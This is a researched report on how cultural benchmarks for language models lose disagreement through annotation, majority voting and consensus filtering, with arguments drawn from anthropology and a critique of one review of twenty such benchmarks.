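# How cultural benchmarks for language models lose disagreement and come to look neutral

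## How a cultural benchmark is built and where disagreement can drop out

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers and companies use benchmarks to measure and compare language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Each question or scenario is an item, and the answer that counts as correct is its gold label. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. In the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, for example, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to solve grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer.

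A cultural benchmark does the same for the customs, knowledge or values of a group, usually a country. Turning the phenomenon into a task is harder here because, unlike a sum, a question about a custom may not have one correct answer. Two people who know the custom equally well may disagree about what it requires, and anthropologists tend to regard such disputes as part of a culture. Whether the score measures what the benchmark's name suggests is a question of construct validity, a term from psychological testing.

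Developers still have good reasons to want such tests. OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025), which announced a test on Indian languages and culture, lists several: about 80% of people do not speak English as their main language, India is ChatGPT's second-largest market, and the best models scored so close together near the top of an older multilingual test that it no longer showed much progress. Fairness is another reason. *CulturalBench* (Chiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) tested 29 models on customs from 45 countries and regions and found that they did worst on North Africa, South America and the Middle East. That shortfall would be hard to demonstrate without counting right and wrong answers.

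### From a group to a question

Suppose a developer wants an item on who performs a parent's last rites in India, a question on which Indians disagree. *How Indians View Gender Roles in Families and Society* (Evans, Sahgal and colleagues, 2022) reported a Pew Research Center survey of 29,999 Indian adults. Asked who should have the primary responsibility for a parent's last rites or burial rituals, 63% said sons, 35% said both sons and daughters, and 1% said daughters. Some women, including the actress Mandira Bedi, have publicly challenged the norm by lighting a relative's funeral pyre. Men's and women's answers differed only modestly throughout the survey, so the disagreement is not simply between men and women. The arithmetic below rounds the split between "sons" and the other answers to 60/40.

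The developer must first specify whose custom this is, which requires a measurable stand-in, or proxy, for culture. *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (Adilazuarda et al., 2024) sorts the proxies in use into demographic ones, such as country, religion or language, and semantic ones, such as food, kinship or etiquette. The item on last rites uses one of each, a country and a family ritual. Choosing country determines who counts as a minority, because the 40% might be a majority within one religion, caste or city and hardly exist in another.

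The developer next takes content from a source such as a survey, an encyclopedia, a web forum, people's own memories, or another language model. If the source is a guidebook which states that the eldest son lights the pyre, the minority view never becomes a candidate answer. Generating the content by machine can have the same effect, and developers sometimes do so partly because people disagree. For *VideoNorms*, a benchmark built on American and Chinese television clips, Varimalla, Xu and colleagues (2025) first asked people to write down the norms they saw. They gave this up because it was slow and expensive, and because the many possible norms left room for "a lot of disagreement". They then had a Google model propose the norms and people correct them.

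Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026), in *The Consensus Trap*, a review of 346 papers on how researchers produce labels, warn that people who check a machine's suggestion are more likely to confirm it than to make the effort to disagree. That worry is reasonable, though the checkers in *VideoNorms* changed between 42% and 53% of the fields for the Chinese shows and 18% to 26% for the American ones. But they could not easily add a norm that the model had never proposed.

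Then the developer writes the item:

> In an Indian family, who should perform a parent's last rites?
> A. The sons
> B. Sons and daughters alike
> C. The daughters
> D. A neighbour

The word "should" matters a great deal here. If the developer had written "who usually performs", many people who want daughters to take part would still choose A, because they know what usually happens. The wording would have removed the disagreement before anyone voted. I don't think this makes the "usually" version a bad item, since it is about how often something happens and has a right answer that a model should be able to give. The problem is treating the score as a measure of how well the model understands what Indians think is proper.

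The developer now needs annotators, the people whose answers will become gold labels. *CulturalBench* used five per region, recruited through an online work platform by nationality and where they had lived before age 18. *Macaron* (2026), a multilingual benchmark of cultural reasoning, used three native verifiers per cultural context, and *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), which covers safety and cultural sensitivity, used two annotators per country. On panels this small, a minority view can be missing by chance. If 40% of a population hold a view, a random panel of five will include nobody who holds it about 8% of the time, a panel of three 22% of the time, and a panel of two 36% of the time. If only 10% hold the view, a panel of five will include nobody who holds it 59% of the time.

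### Five votes, one answer

Aggregation turns several annotators' answers into one gold label, usually by majority vote. If a population is split 60/40 on a question and five annotators are drawn from it at random, the binomial formula gives the probability of each possible vote. For example, the three annotators who hold the larger view can be picked from the five in ten ways, so the probability of a 3–2 vote for that view is 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4², or 34.6%.

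| Votes for "the sons" | Votes for "sons and daughters alike" | Chance | Answer by simple majority | Answer if four must agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 7.8% | The sons | The sons |
| 4 | 1 | 25.9% | The sons | The sons |
| 3 | 2 | 34.6% | The sons | Item dropped |
| 2 | 3 | 23.0% | Both | Item dropped |
| 1 | 4 | 7.7% | Both | Both |
| 0 | 5 | 1.0% | Both | Both |

A simple majority therefore makes the larger view the gold label about 68% of the time and the smaller view about 32% of the time. With 25 annotators, the larger view wins about 85% of the time, so the vote is a better guide to which view is larger. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) recommends more annotators per item for a related reason, which is that they make comparisons between models more reliable. But if the developer still publishes only one answer, adding annotators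 makes it more likely that the view held by the 40% is left out.

Many developers add a consensus filter, a rule that drops items on which too few annotators agree. If at least four of five annotators must agree, about 58% of items on which the population splits 60/40 are dropped, 34% are kept with the majority view as the answer, and 9% are kept with the minority view. The filter partly works, since the majority view is the gold label in about four of every five surviving items. But it also shifts the benchmark toward settled customs. An item with a 90/10 split passes 92% of the time, against 42% for a 60/40 item, so a set that began with equal numbers of each would end with more than two near-settled customs for every disputed one.

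These figures are correct only if annotators report their own view. Munir and colleagues describe data workers who give the answer they think the client wants, for fear of losing pay. If one in four of the minority switched to "the sons" for this reason, the votes would split 70/30, and the share of such items kept with "the sons" as the answer would rise from 34% to 53%.

Chiu and colleagues applied the four-of-five rule to more than 3,000 questions and kept 1,696. The questions they removed were not necessarily about disputed customs, because a question would also fail if it was confusing or if annotators could not answer it. The researchers also let annotators choose several answers, so a question about last rites could in principle have been kept with both A and B marked correct.

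Scoring is the last step. Bean and colleagues found that 81.3% of the benchmarks they reviewed used exact matching at least in part. Under that rule, a model gets the point for picking A but not B, and it can't earn credit for indicating that Indians disagree. Other rules can allow for disagreement. In IndQA, for example, experts write weighted criteria for each question, and a criterion could reward an answer for mentioning the dispute if the expert thought to include it.

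A user of the benchmark sees a question, four options and the letter A. The item would look the same after a 5–0 vote or a 4–1 vote, or if the whole country agreed. If the panel had by chance voted 1–4, the letter would be B, and nothing would show that this was the minority's answer in the country. Nor can users see that the filter removed an item. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) reports that most datasets come with aggregated labels only. In many of the tasks it examined, a significant proportion of annotators agreed poorly with the majority label, and annotators' level of agreement could vary by social group.

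Taking the majority answer to each item separately can produce a combination of answers that no respondent gave. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) points out that majority labels may be inconsistent with one another, since a different majority can decide each one. In the Pew survey, 64% favoured equal inheritance for sons and daughters, 58% thought both should care for ageing parents, and 63% thought sons should be responsible for last rites. An answer key built from those majorities describes an Indian who holds all three views, but the percentages alone do not guarantee that any respondent did.

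### Error, ambiguity and contestation

Annotators can give different answers without disagreeing about a norm. One may have clicked the wrong option, which is an error. Another may have read "perform" as "pay for", which is an ambiguity in the question. Contestation means that people understand the question, answer it carefully and still disagree about what the norm is, what it means or who has the authority to say so.

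Researchers make these distinctions slightly differently. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) separate errors, where an annotator has no valid reason for a label, from variation, where the reasons are valid. Annotators first explain each label they give, then judge whether each pairing of label and explanation is valid. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) divides ambiguity further. The instructions may be too loose, as when nobody has told annotators whether "Berlin" in "Berlin decided" is a place or a government, or the text may lack context, as with a reclaimed slur whose author is unknown.

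The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A second look removes an error, and better wording removes an ambiguity, but neither will persuade the 40% that daughters should stand aside. Yet *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) lists the same remedy for subjectivity as for ambiguity, which is to improve the instructions and refine the label scheme. When a custom is in dispute, improving the instructions can amount to telling annotators which side to take.

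The share of disagreement caused by error will vary by task. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two datasets in which people rated chatbot answers. Over 30% of the examples contained disagreement, and error alone explained fewer than a quarter of those cases. The items were not cultural, so the proportion may not hold for cultural benchmarks, but it is evidence against treating every disagreement as a mistake.

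*VideoNorms* shows how hard it can be to interpret disagreement. All three annotators agreed on 54.0% of the American items and only 14.2% of the Chinese ones. After further votes and a four-of-five filter, the benchmark held 273 American and 269 Chinese items, so the difference is not visible in its make-up. Agreement here meant agreement on several fields at once, and the annotators had rewritten far more of the machine's Chinese text. When they settled on the same norm, they mostly agreed on whether the characters had followed it. The gap therefore does not by itself show that Chinese viewers dispute their norms more. Varimalla and colleagues say they will release the full annotations, which would let others check.

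### Two claims to test

AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) wrote in their preprint, *Hire Your Anthropologist!*, that abstraction in benchmark design "preserves the illusion of neutrality, but erases contestation and dissent", a point they credited to a conference tutorial by Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues. The version that AlKhamissi and colleagues (2026) published the following March omits the sentence from its main text but keeps the objection that benchmarks assume consensus where people disagree.

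Losing disagreement and appearing neutral are separate problems, and a benchmark can have one without the other. A developer could drop every minority answer and call the result "what most Indians told us in 2020", which would erase disagreement without claiming neutrality. Another could publish every vote but still present the total as a model's cultural competence, without acknowledging that people chose the country, the questions and the annotators.

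To show that a benchmark erased disagreement, a critic needs evidence from a survey, fieldwork or the annotators' own answers that people disagreed, and evidence that error or ambiguity does not explain the disagreement. The critic must then identify the step at which the disagreement dropped out and check that the released data do not preserve it, for instance as soft labels, which record the share of annotators who gave each answer.

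Showing that a benchmark creates an illusion of neutrality requires different evidence. Its design must reflect choices made from some standpoint, and its developers must present the score, or its users must take it, as though it came from none. Developers' disclosures are part of this evidence. OpenAI warns that IndQA is not a leaderboard of languages. It also warns that keeping only questions most of its own models had failed may distort comparisons with other companies' models. Users can learn about part of the design from these warnings, but not whether Indians would dispute the experts' answers.

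## The anthropological argument: practice and dispute against scale and number

AlKhamissi and colleagues trace the six design faults they find in cultural benchmarks to a conflict they see between what language model researchers want and how anthropologists understand culture. Researchers who build and test language models want methods that produce numbers and that scale, meaning they can grow without changing their parts or framework. Anthropologists understand culture as situated practice, which is what people do in a particular setting, with a meaning that depends on that setting. If the two really conflict, a careful developer could fix individual questions and still lose much of what anthropologists mean by culture. The paper states the conflict in one sentence and cites the works behind it briefly, so readers have to consult those works to test the argument.

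### From lists of traits to the meaning of a wink

In 1871 the English anthropologist Edward Tylor defined culture as a "complex whole" that includes knowledge, beliefs, arts, morals, law, customs and other habits people acquire as members of a society. Defining culture with a list encourages people to collect the items on it, and some anthropologists did. In the 1930s Alfred Kroeber, at the University of California, sent field workers to Native American communities across western North America with long lists of customs and objects to mark as present or absent in each group. The resulting tables look much like the answer key of a cultural benchmark.

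AlKhamissi and colleagues associate trait lists with Kroeber's teacher, Franz Boas, which seems a little unfair. In 1887 Boas objected to museums that put similar objects from different peoples side by side, as though a similar shape meant a similar purpose. Among his examples was the rattle, which one people may use to drive away spirits and another may give to children who enjoy the noise. A list that records only whether each people has rattles would miss this difference. In the encyclopedia entry *Culture*, Brumann (2026) also credits Boas and his students with persuading a wide public that social life makes human groups differ, at a time when scientific racism still had a following.

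Geertz (1973), in *The Interpretation of Cultures*, made a similar point about behaviour, using an example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Two boys rapidly contract their right eyelids, one because of a twitch and the other to signal to a friend. A third boy mocks the second by winking clumsily, and may practise first in front of a mirror. A camera would record much the same movement each time. Ryle called "rapidly contracting his right eyelids" a thin description. A thick description gives the meaning of the movement, for example that the boy is rehearsing a parody of a friend's wink. To do so, it has to refer to the public code that makes a wink a signal.

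Geertz's longer example is a story an informant told him in 1968 about events in the highlands of Morocco in 1912. Robbers from a Berber tribe stole goods from a Jewish trader called Cohen and killed two of his visitors. Under a trade pact with a local sheikh, Cohen could claim four or five times the value of the goods in damages. The French, who had just arrived, had banned such pacts, but a captain told Cohen he could pursue his claim at his own risk. Cohen, the sheikh and a few armed men seized the herds of the robbers' tribe, and after long talks the two sides settled on five hundred sheep. When Cohen drove them home, the French refused to believe his story, imprisoned him as a spy and took the sheep.

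Suppose a benchmark item asked what a robbed trader was owed in that place and year. "Four or five times the value of the goods" is correct under the pact, but the pact had no force under French rules. The robbers' tribe paid, but Geertz points out that it might have treated the seizure of its sheep as a real raid and fought. The item could have a defensible answer and still leave out the story's subject, which is how people worked out, by force and negotiation, whose rules applied.

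Geertz also attacked a definition of culture that many benchmark developers would probably accept. The anthropologist Ward Goodenough had defined a society's culture as whatever one has to know or believe to behave acceptably to its members. An anthropologist could then describe a culture by writing out its rules, as a sort of algorithm for passing as a native. Geertz replied that knowing how to wink is not winking, and that having a violin and the skill to play it is not playing. He held that culture exists in public, in what people do with and to one another. A developer could fairly answer that users need a chatbot to know the rules, however culture is defined. The developer should then describe the score as a measure of knowledge of rules.

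Critics of benchmarks can quote Geertz, who listed "turning it into traits and counting it" among the ways of escaping the difficulty of interpreting culture, and called the claims of ethnographers "essentially contestable". But the second phrase refers to disagreement among anthropologists over an interpretation. It doesn't follow that the people they study disagree about their own customs, and evidence of such disagreement has to come from those people.

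### Who writes the account, and about whom

In 1986 James Clifford and George Marcus edited *Writing Culture*, a collection of essays on how anthropologists write. Heintz (2008), in *Ethnographic Cognition and Writing Culture*, describes the book's core project as a reflexive attitude towards the production of ethnographic texts. An anthropologist chooses which informants to quote and which disputes to leave out, and a confident sentence that begins "the Nuer believe" hides those choices. Clifford held that an account can be true and still partial, because a particular person wrote it, and he denied that this made ethnography mere literature. Particular people also write a benchmark's gold labels, and the benchmark's users usually know less about those people than a reader knows about an anthropologist.

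Abu-Lughod (1991), in *Writing Against Culture*, went further and questioned the concept of culture itself, calling it "the essential tool for making other". Generalising from particular people to "the Bedouin" hides the differences among them and makes the group look less changeable and more unlike the reader than it is. Abu-Lughod thought feminist and "halfie" anthropologists were especially well placed to notice this, and complained that *Writing Culture* had left out both. "Halfies" are people whose national or cultural identity is mixed because of migration, schooling abroad or parentage. Her remedy was to write about particular people and the choices they faced, rather than typical members of a group.

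Abu-Lughod's fieldwork in a Bedouin community in Egypt, described in *Veiled Sentiments* (1986), gives this argument some support. In ordinary conversation, people there upheld a code of honour and made light of losses in love. The same people expressed grief and longing in short lyric poems that they recited to those close to them. Abu-Lughod later told *American Ethnologist* that she considered this discovery about women's poetry the book's lasting contribution. If five annotators from the community were asked how a person should take the end of a marriage, they might all sincerely give the answer that fits the code. Whether the poems count as dissent is open to interpretation, but adding more annotators would not reveal them if everyone answered as they do in ordinary conversation.

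Generalising about a culture can also have political consequences. In *Do Muslim Women Really Need Saving?*, Abu-Lughod objected to the use of "the Muslim woman" as a cultural icon when Americans justified intervention in Afghanistan as a way of liberating Afghan women. She argued that such icons obscure the history and politics that shaped those women's lives.

In *Beyond "Culture"*, Gupta and Ferguson (1992) criticized treating the country as the unit of culture. People speak of "Indian culture" or "Thai culture" as though cultural borders matched national ones. Gupta and Ferguson asked what culture belongs to a farm worker who spends half of each year in Mexico and half in the United States. They also found it inadequate to divide a country into subcultures, because this keeps the national frame in place.

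Gupta and Ferguson also argued that differences between groups come partly from contact and unequal power. Their main case is the San-speaking peoples of the Kalahari desert, whom a widely admired book had presented as isolated survivors of an ancient way of life. They countered with the research of Edwin Wilmsen, who found that these peoples had long been part of a regional economy and had often kept cattle. Their apparent isolation and poverty were recent, the result of two centuries of dispossession. If Wilmsen is right, a quiz question about traditional San foraging could present the effects of losing cattle and land as an ancient custom.

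### Situated action and interchangeable parts

The term "situated action" became well known through *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), in which the anthropologist Lucy Suchman studied people using a photocopier at Xerox. The designers of the machine's help system assumed that each user was following a plan. The system displayed the next instruction when its sensors registered that the user had completed a step. Suchman filmed pairs of first-time users. The sensors could register an open cover or a pressed button, but not what the users said to each other or why they pressed the button. If the users misunderstood an instruction but happened to produce the expected signal, the system displayed the next one.

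Suchman concluded that people use plans as resources when they act, and that a plan does not determine what they do. A canoeist may plan a route down some rapids, but once in the water has to respond to the current. Customs can work the same way. A family may know that a son lights the funeral pyre, and still have to decide how the custom applies when its only son is abroad and the funeral is tomorrow.

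Anna Tsing, who did fieldwork in the forests of Indonesian Borneo, used the word "friction" for what happens when general ideas meet particular places. In *Friction* (2005) she compared it to the grip of a tyre on a road. A wheel spinning in the air goes nowhere, and an idea such as nature conservation has an effect only through contact with people who change it. In one case, village leaders, young nature lovers and national environmental campaigners worked together to protect a forest while giving different accounts of what they were doing. AlKhamissi and colleagues cite the book for the view that disagreement is a basic feature of cultural life. The forest case also shows that people can act together without first settling their disagreement, which a test that requires consensus would miss.

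Tsing's later *On Nonscalability* (2012), which bears more directly on benchmarks, defines scalability as "the ability to expand without distorting the framework". She argues that things become scalable only when people make them self-contained and static. Her model is the European plantation in the Americas. Colonisers cleared away the local people and plants, then brought in crops and enslaved workers from elsewhere. Sugar cane grown from cuttings was much the same in every field, and the planters had separated the workers from the relationships that tied them to a place. A planter could therefore add another field, or replace one worker with another, without reorganising the rest.

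The comparison with a benchmark concerns only its form, since writing a quiz question is nothing like enslaving people. A project can expand in this way only if its elements are independent of their neighbours, interchangeable, and unchanged by contact. Benchmark items meet these conditions well. The score on one item does not usually depend on the item before it, each correct answer adds a point, and the answer key stays the same after release. A developer can add five hundred questions or another country and keep the same scoring rule.

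Decisions about last rites do not meet these conditions well. They depend on who has died, who is left, and what relatives did last time. A daughter who lights a pyre may make it easier for the next daughter to do so. Tsing adds that scalable projects depend on nonscalable things even as they deny or erase them. In a benchmark, the answer marked correct depends on an annotator's years of attending family funerals. But Tsing also concludes that scalability "never fulfills its own promises", and that this is why the world remains diverse. Her theory gives critics reason to look for a loss in any project that expands this way, but it doesn't show how large the loss will be.

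### How a count comes to look impartial

Tsing's argument explains what a project may lose when it grows, but not why people trust the number it produces. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian of science Theodore Porter asked why officials and professionals give up their own judgement for a rule of calculation, and found that they often did so when outsiders distrusted them. The US Army Corps of Engineers developed strict cost-benefit analysis for its dams and canals while rival agencies and other opponents were challenging its decisions. British actuaries in the nineteenth century resisted a similar demand and told Parliament that their work required judgement.

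A number that comes from a public rule is useful among strangers, because readers don't have to know or trust the person who calculated it. Porter calls this mechanical objectivity. It limits how far personal preference can affect the way a rule is applied, but it doesn't guarantee that the rule is good. Benchmarks have this kind of objectivity, since anyone with the items and the key can check a score. A score that anyone can reproduce may still depend on a particular standpoint, though it is easy to mistake it for neutral. If a key counts only "the sons" as correct, every laboratory can get the same score, but that score will still measure agreement with one side.

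In *Commensuration as a Social Process* (1998), the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens define commensuration as the transformation of different qualities into a common metric. Espeland studied a proposed dam in Arizona that would have flooded the reservation of a Yavapai community. Federal planners tried to compare the dam with its alternatives on common scales, but many Yavapai held that no price could apply to the land. Such a calculation can record a very high value for the land, but not the claim that valuing it this way is wrong.

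Commensuration happens twice in a cultural benchmark. First, the answer options leave no room for someone who thinks that outsiders have no business asking, or that the answer depends on who wants to know. Then the score adds unlike things together. On a test with nine questions about festival food and one about funerals, a model that gets only the funeral question wrong scores 90%, and so does a model that gets only one food question wrong, although the difference could matter a great deal to a grieving user.

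Sally Engle Merry, an anthropologist of law, followed the people who make international indicators, the numbers that governments and campaigners use to compare countries. In *The Seductions of Quantification* (2016) she studied indicators of violence against women, human trafficking and human rights. People who had worked on earlier indicators tended to have the most influence over new ones, and committees favoured what they could measure with existing data. The experts argued openly over categories, and the arguments were political as well as technical. Someone who later read a country's figure could see little of this.

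Merry's account helps explain how an illusion of neutrality can arise without anyone setting out to deceive. Each person passes on a slightly simpler version of what they received. Something similar could happen to a benchmark score as it moves from a paper to a ranking of models and then to a product announcement. Merry's evidence is about international indicators, so it cannot show whether this has happened to a particular cultural benchmark.

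### The argument in five premises

Together these works supply an argument that none of them states in full:

1. People enact their culture in particular settings, and dispute it.
2. A benchmark needs items that mean the same everywhere.
3. A benchmark therefore keeps what survives removal from its setting.
4. What survives is mostly the official or dominant version.
5. The score hides these choices, and so looks neutral.

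The first four premises are about erasure, and the last is about the illusion of neutrality.

#### Is culture shared or disputed?

Few anthropologists would deny that people enact and dispute their culture, but they differ over what this rules out. In *Writing for Culture*, Brumann (1999) replied to Abu-Lughod and other critics that anthropologists should keep the word "culture" for the clusters of common concepts, emotions and practices that arise when people interact regularly. In a table with a row for each person and a column for each thing that somebody thinks or does, no two rows would match exactly and hardly any column would have a tick in every row, but the ticks would not be scattered at random. As Brumann later put it, most Japanese greet each other differently from most Italians, and an anthropologist who bans the word "culture" still needs a name for that fact. Sahlins (1999),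 in *Two or three things that I know about culture*, was equally impatient with the critics, and remarked that earlier anthropologists at least had "no paralysing fear of structure".

These clusters overlap. In Kyoto, Brumann met urban planners who knew far more about German planning law than he did, although he is German and some of them had never been to Germany. A Kyoto planner belongs with the neighbours on a question about greetings but may belong with planners in Germany on one about zoning. Nationality is therefore a good proxy for culture on some questions and a poor one on others, and researchers can find out which by counting. Dissent can also follow a pattern, as when people agree on most things but divide in a regular way over matters of taste. Anthropologists can measure such patterns with cultural consensus theory.

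Brumann's reply works well against the strong view that any general statement about a culture distorts it. "Most Japanese bow when they greet each other" is a general statement that leaves room for those who don't. The reply is a weaker defense of a benchmark that gives one answer, because the clusters are distributions, which a single answer doesn't capture. Some critics would reject the reply altogether. Ly (2006) describes them as objecting less to the definition of culture than to anthropology's own part in producing knowledge about other people, which a better definition would not change.

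Dissent also depends on a norm. A woman who lights a relative's funeral pyre publicly challenges custom only because others know that men usually do it. Similarly, Geertz's third boy can get a laugh with a mock wink only if people know what a real one is. A language model that can't identify the norm can't interpret the protest either, so a question about the norm tests an ability that the critics themselves should value. This justifies asking who usually performs last rites, although a model could answer correctly without recognizing that anyone disputes the custom.

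#### What survives removal from its setting?

The premise that items must mean the same everywhere is ambiguous, because "everywhere" could mean in every use or in every country. Models can be compared only if they all face the same questions under the same scoring rule, but those questions do not have to mean the same in every country. IndQA covers only India, and *CulturalBench* has different questions for different regions, so their items only need to keep the same meaning each time they are used. Items must mean the same across countries when researchers ask one survey question in many countries and compare the answers, and this requirement is part of the dispute over the national averages of the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede.

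Even the weaker requirement takes practices partly out of their settings, though how much of the setting is lost depends on the item. A developer can write some of it into a question, for example by stating that the dead woman had two daughters who cared for her and a son who had not visited for years. Ethnographers also take practices out of their settings. Geertz described their work as writing down a passing event so that others could consult it later. Cohen's story reached Geertz's readers about sixty years after the event, in English, on about two pages. It kept three conflicting views of the trade pact because Geertz had room for them and wanted to include them.

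Suchman's work implies a limit to this, since no description can include every circumstance that might turn out to matter. That limit applies to a monograph as well as to a multiple-choice question, and the more practical difference between the two is length. A developer who needs thousands of items that a program can score has a strong incentive to keep them short. Scale is harmful mostly because it creates this incentive.

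None of this implies that what survives is mostly the official or dominant version. That is an empirical claim, and Cohen's story provides a counterexample. Officially, the trade pact had ceased to exist, so a developer who worked from French regulations would have written a key in which the trader could claim nothing under it. A developer who asked five members of the sheikh's tribe might well have got five votes for the traditional damages, and that key would have recorded the rules of a colonised people against those of their government. The question would have lost its setting in both cases, but the choice of source and annotators would have determined whose rules the key recorded.

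The "official" view can also differ from the "dominant" one. A majority vote favours whichever view is more common among the annotators, and the more common view in a country may belong to people with little power. But if the annotators are mainly educated city dwellers with good internet access, the vote may favour a view that most of the country rejects. These are different biases, and a critic who calls both "dominance" will have trouble saying what evidence would count against the charge.

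Gupta and Ferguson point to research on how states and national elites construct and maintain a national culture. A developer who draws on schoolbooks or tourist boards will therefore probably pick up some of this official version. But Gupta and Ferguson also note that anticolonial movements and stateless peoples have made powerful images of a homeland, so a simple national picture can come from a government's opponents too.

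Benchmarks may also be biased towards the exotic. Keesing, in *Theories of Culture Revisited*, complained that anthropologists overstate difference because they are looking for radical otherness. Developers have a similar incentive if they want questions that outsiders get wrong. They would then leave out what a group shares with its neighbours and keep the more striking customs, whether or not the powerful favour them. Telling these possibilities apart requires comparing each benchmark with surveys or fieldwork.

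#### Does the score hide the choices?

How neutral a benchmark score looks depends on how people report it. Suppose two developers use identical questions. One announces that a model has 82% "cultural competence", which hides the choices that went into the number. The other reports that the model agreed with the majority of five annotators per country on 82% of the questions, explains how the annotators were recruited, and releases every vote.

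*Writing Culture* encouraged anthropologists to make their own part in an account visible. Benchmark developers can do the same, and in one respect they can do it better, because anyone can count a set of published votes again, while a reader of Geertz cannot go back and question Cohen. Older ethnographies were often harder to check than a table of results. Brumann writes that ethnographers used to mute variation and present a kind of cultural average as the view of a whole society. A reader who sees "The Bedouin believe" cannot tell how many people the writer asked, so giving up numbers does not protect against false authority.

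Disclosure has limits, however, for the reasons Porter and Merry identified. People like a number partly because they don't have to examine the method behind it, so they may repeat the 82% without the explanation.

Giving up on counting would also harm some of the people the critics want to protect. An anthropologist in one village might meet a woman who thinks daughters should share responsibility for last rites, and understand her reasons far better than a pollster could, but would not know whether a few thousand people or hundreds of millions shared her view. The Pew survey lets critics say that a benchmark with one answer leaves out a large minority.

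Merry criticised quantification, but she recognised that campaigners against violence against women wanted statistics because governments found it easier to ignore a problem that nobody had measured. Scores also make it harder to ignore the regions that models serve badly, as *CulturalBench* showed. The engineers Porter studied adopted strict calculation because outsiders would not take their word, and people whom a company has neglected are outsiders in much the same sense.

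A critic can reply that counting helps only the groups somebody thought to count. A benchmark with one score for Morocco could show that a model serves Moroccans badly while hiding that it serves Berber speakers worst. That is a good argument for counting more groups and publishing the votes. AlKhamissi and colleagues would not object in principle, since they hope computational methods can help anthropological insights to scale. But finer counting would not have found the grief in the Bedouin poems, which Abu-Lughod heard because she lived in the community and people came to trust her.

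## What a review of twenty cultural benchmarks found

The anthropologists' arguments give reasons to expect that cultural benchmarks lose disagreement, but confirming this requires examining the benchmarks. AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) examined 20 of them in *Hire Your Anthropologist!* and described six recurring faults, including the assumption that people agree when they don't. The list is useful, but the table behind it contains so many mistakes that its totals are unreliable.

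The authors picked the benchmarks by hand to cover a range of task formats, and preferred widely cited tests that researchers use to support claims about cultural competence. They acknowledge that the sample is not statistically representative, and argue that close reading of a few cases suits the subject better than a large survey. They also left out three datasets, PRISM, Value Kaleidoscope and Social Norms in Cinema, which they credit with progress towards pluralistic perspectives. Because the sample omits some of the most likely exceptions, the review can't establish how common a fault is in the field.

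### Four ways of framing culture

AlKhamissi and colleagues sort the benchmarks by how they treat culture. Some treat it as knowledge, meaning facts and traditions that a model can recall. BLEnD, for example, has 52,600 questions about everyday life in 16 regions. One might be which dishes are typical at a child's birthday in Mexico. Other benchmarks treat culture as preference, a set of shared attitudes that developers usually take from surveys or pooled judgements. Their examples include NormAd, a benchmark about what behaviour is acceptable in each of 75 countries.

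The review's dynamics framing is closest to the anthropologists' view, since it concerns what people do with language in a particular situation. It includes Moral Stories, a collection of short branching narratives about norms and the consequences of breaking them. The last framing, bias, covers tests of whether a model repeats stereotypes, such as BBQ, which has questions about nine social dimensions in the United States. The review added this framing to fit existing tests and did not take it from anthropology. It concludes that most prominent benchmarks rely on the knowledge and preference framings.

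The framings help because the harm a single gold label does depends on the kind of question. One label can be right for a question of knowledge, such as who usually lights a funeral pyre, but for a question of preference, such as who should light it, one label marks a single view as correct. Developers of bias tests often have good reason to want a single answer, since a model that uses ethnicity to guess who committed a theft is wrong however many people would guess the same.

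### Six faults

The faults concern where the content comes from, how developers define the group, and what they do with people's answers. Several of the review's examples come from three more benchmarks. Social Chemistry 101 collects 292,000 everyday social norms, LLM-GLOBE applies an existing framework of cultural values to text that models write, and MoralBench scores models using a psychological theory of morality. The last column below is this report's own count of the ticks in the review's table.

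| Fault | Example the authors give | Rows ticked, out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Content skewed towards the Western, male and urban users of online platforms | Social Chemistry 101 inherits the biases of Reddit | 20 |
| Country treated as culture | BLEnD's national groups hide ethnic, linguistic and religious differences | 6 |
| A few annotators standing for a whole group | LLM-GLOBE rarely reports who its annotators were | 16 |
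| Moral judgement reduced to survey answers | MoralBench uses a theory that psychologists developed on Western, educated samples | 7 |
| Consensus assumed where people disagree | Social Chemistry 101 collects varied reasoning, but researchers train models on the commonest answer | 6 |
| Questions without their context | BBQ asks about stereotypes without the history behind them | 4 |

The consensus fault bears most directly on the loss of disagreement. According to AlKhamissi and colleagues, six of the twenty benchmarks use majority votes as the correct answer: CASA, CDEval, MoralBench, Moral Stories, NormAd and Social Chemistry 101. That is a modest share for a fault the paper describes as widespread.

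### Checking the ticks

The table has 21 rows, not the 20 stated in its caption. One row is *COCO-LM* (2021), which is not a benchmark but a method of training a language model by having it correct corrupted text and match altered versions of the same passage. Its developers tested the method on GLUE and SQuAD, two general tests of language understanding. Removing the row would bring the total to 20, but the mistake would remain in the text, where the review also discusses COCO-LM as an example of culture-as-dynamics.

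Other rows are hard to identify. In the text, the authors describe CASA as a test of how well web agents (models that carry out tasks on websites) handle social norms, but in the appendix they cite a paper on whether an argument's premises are sufficient for its conclusion. For CultureAtlas, a dataset of cultural assertions, they cite a paper on emotion in dialogue systems. They describe M-Bias once as a way of reducing toxic output and once as a corpus of stereotypes in more than 50 languages. They also include M5, which tests models on images, although they say they left out vision benchmarks.

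The review's ticks also contradict its text in places. It criticises BBQ and CASA for stripping questions of context but ticks neither for that fault. It also criticises LLM-GLOBE over its annotators without ticking the corresponding fault. NormAd and CulturalBench are not ticked for treating countries as cultures, even though NormAd sorts etiquette by country and CulturalBench divides its questions among 45 countries and regions. Moral Stories is ticked for lacking context, although the review uses it as an example of the framing that attends to context.

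*CulturalBench* also has no tick for consensus, even though its four-of-five rule requires more agreement than a majority vote does. Settling a dispute by vote and discarding the disputed question both remove the disagreement from a benchmark, so a table about assumed consensus should probably mark both.

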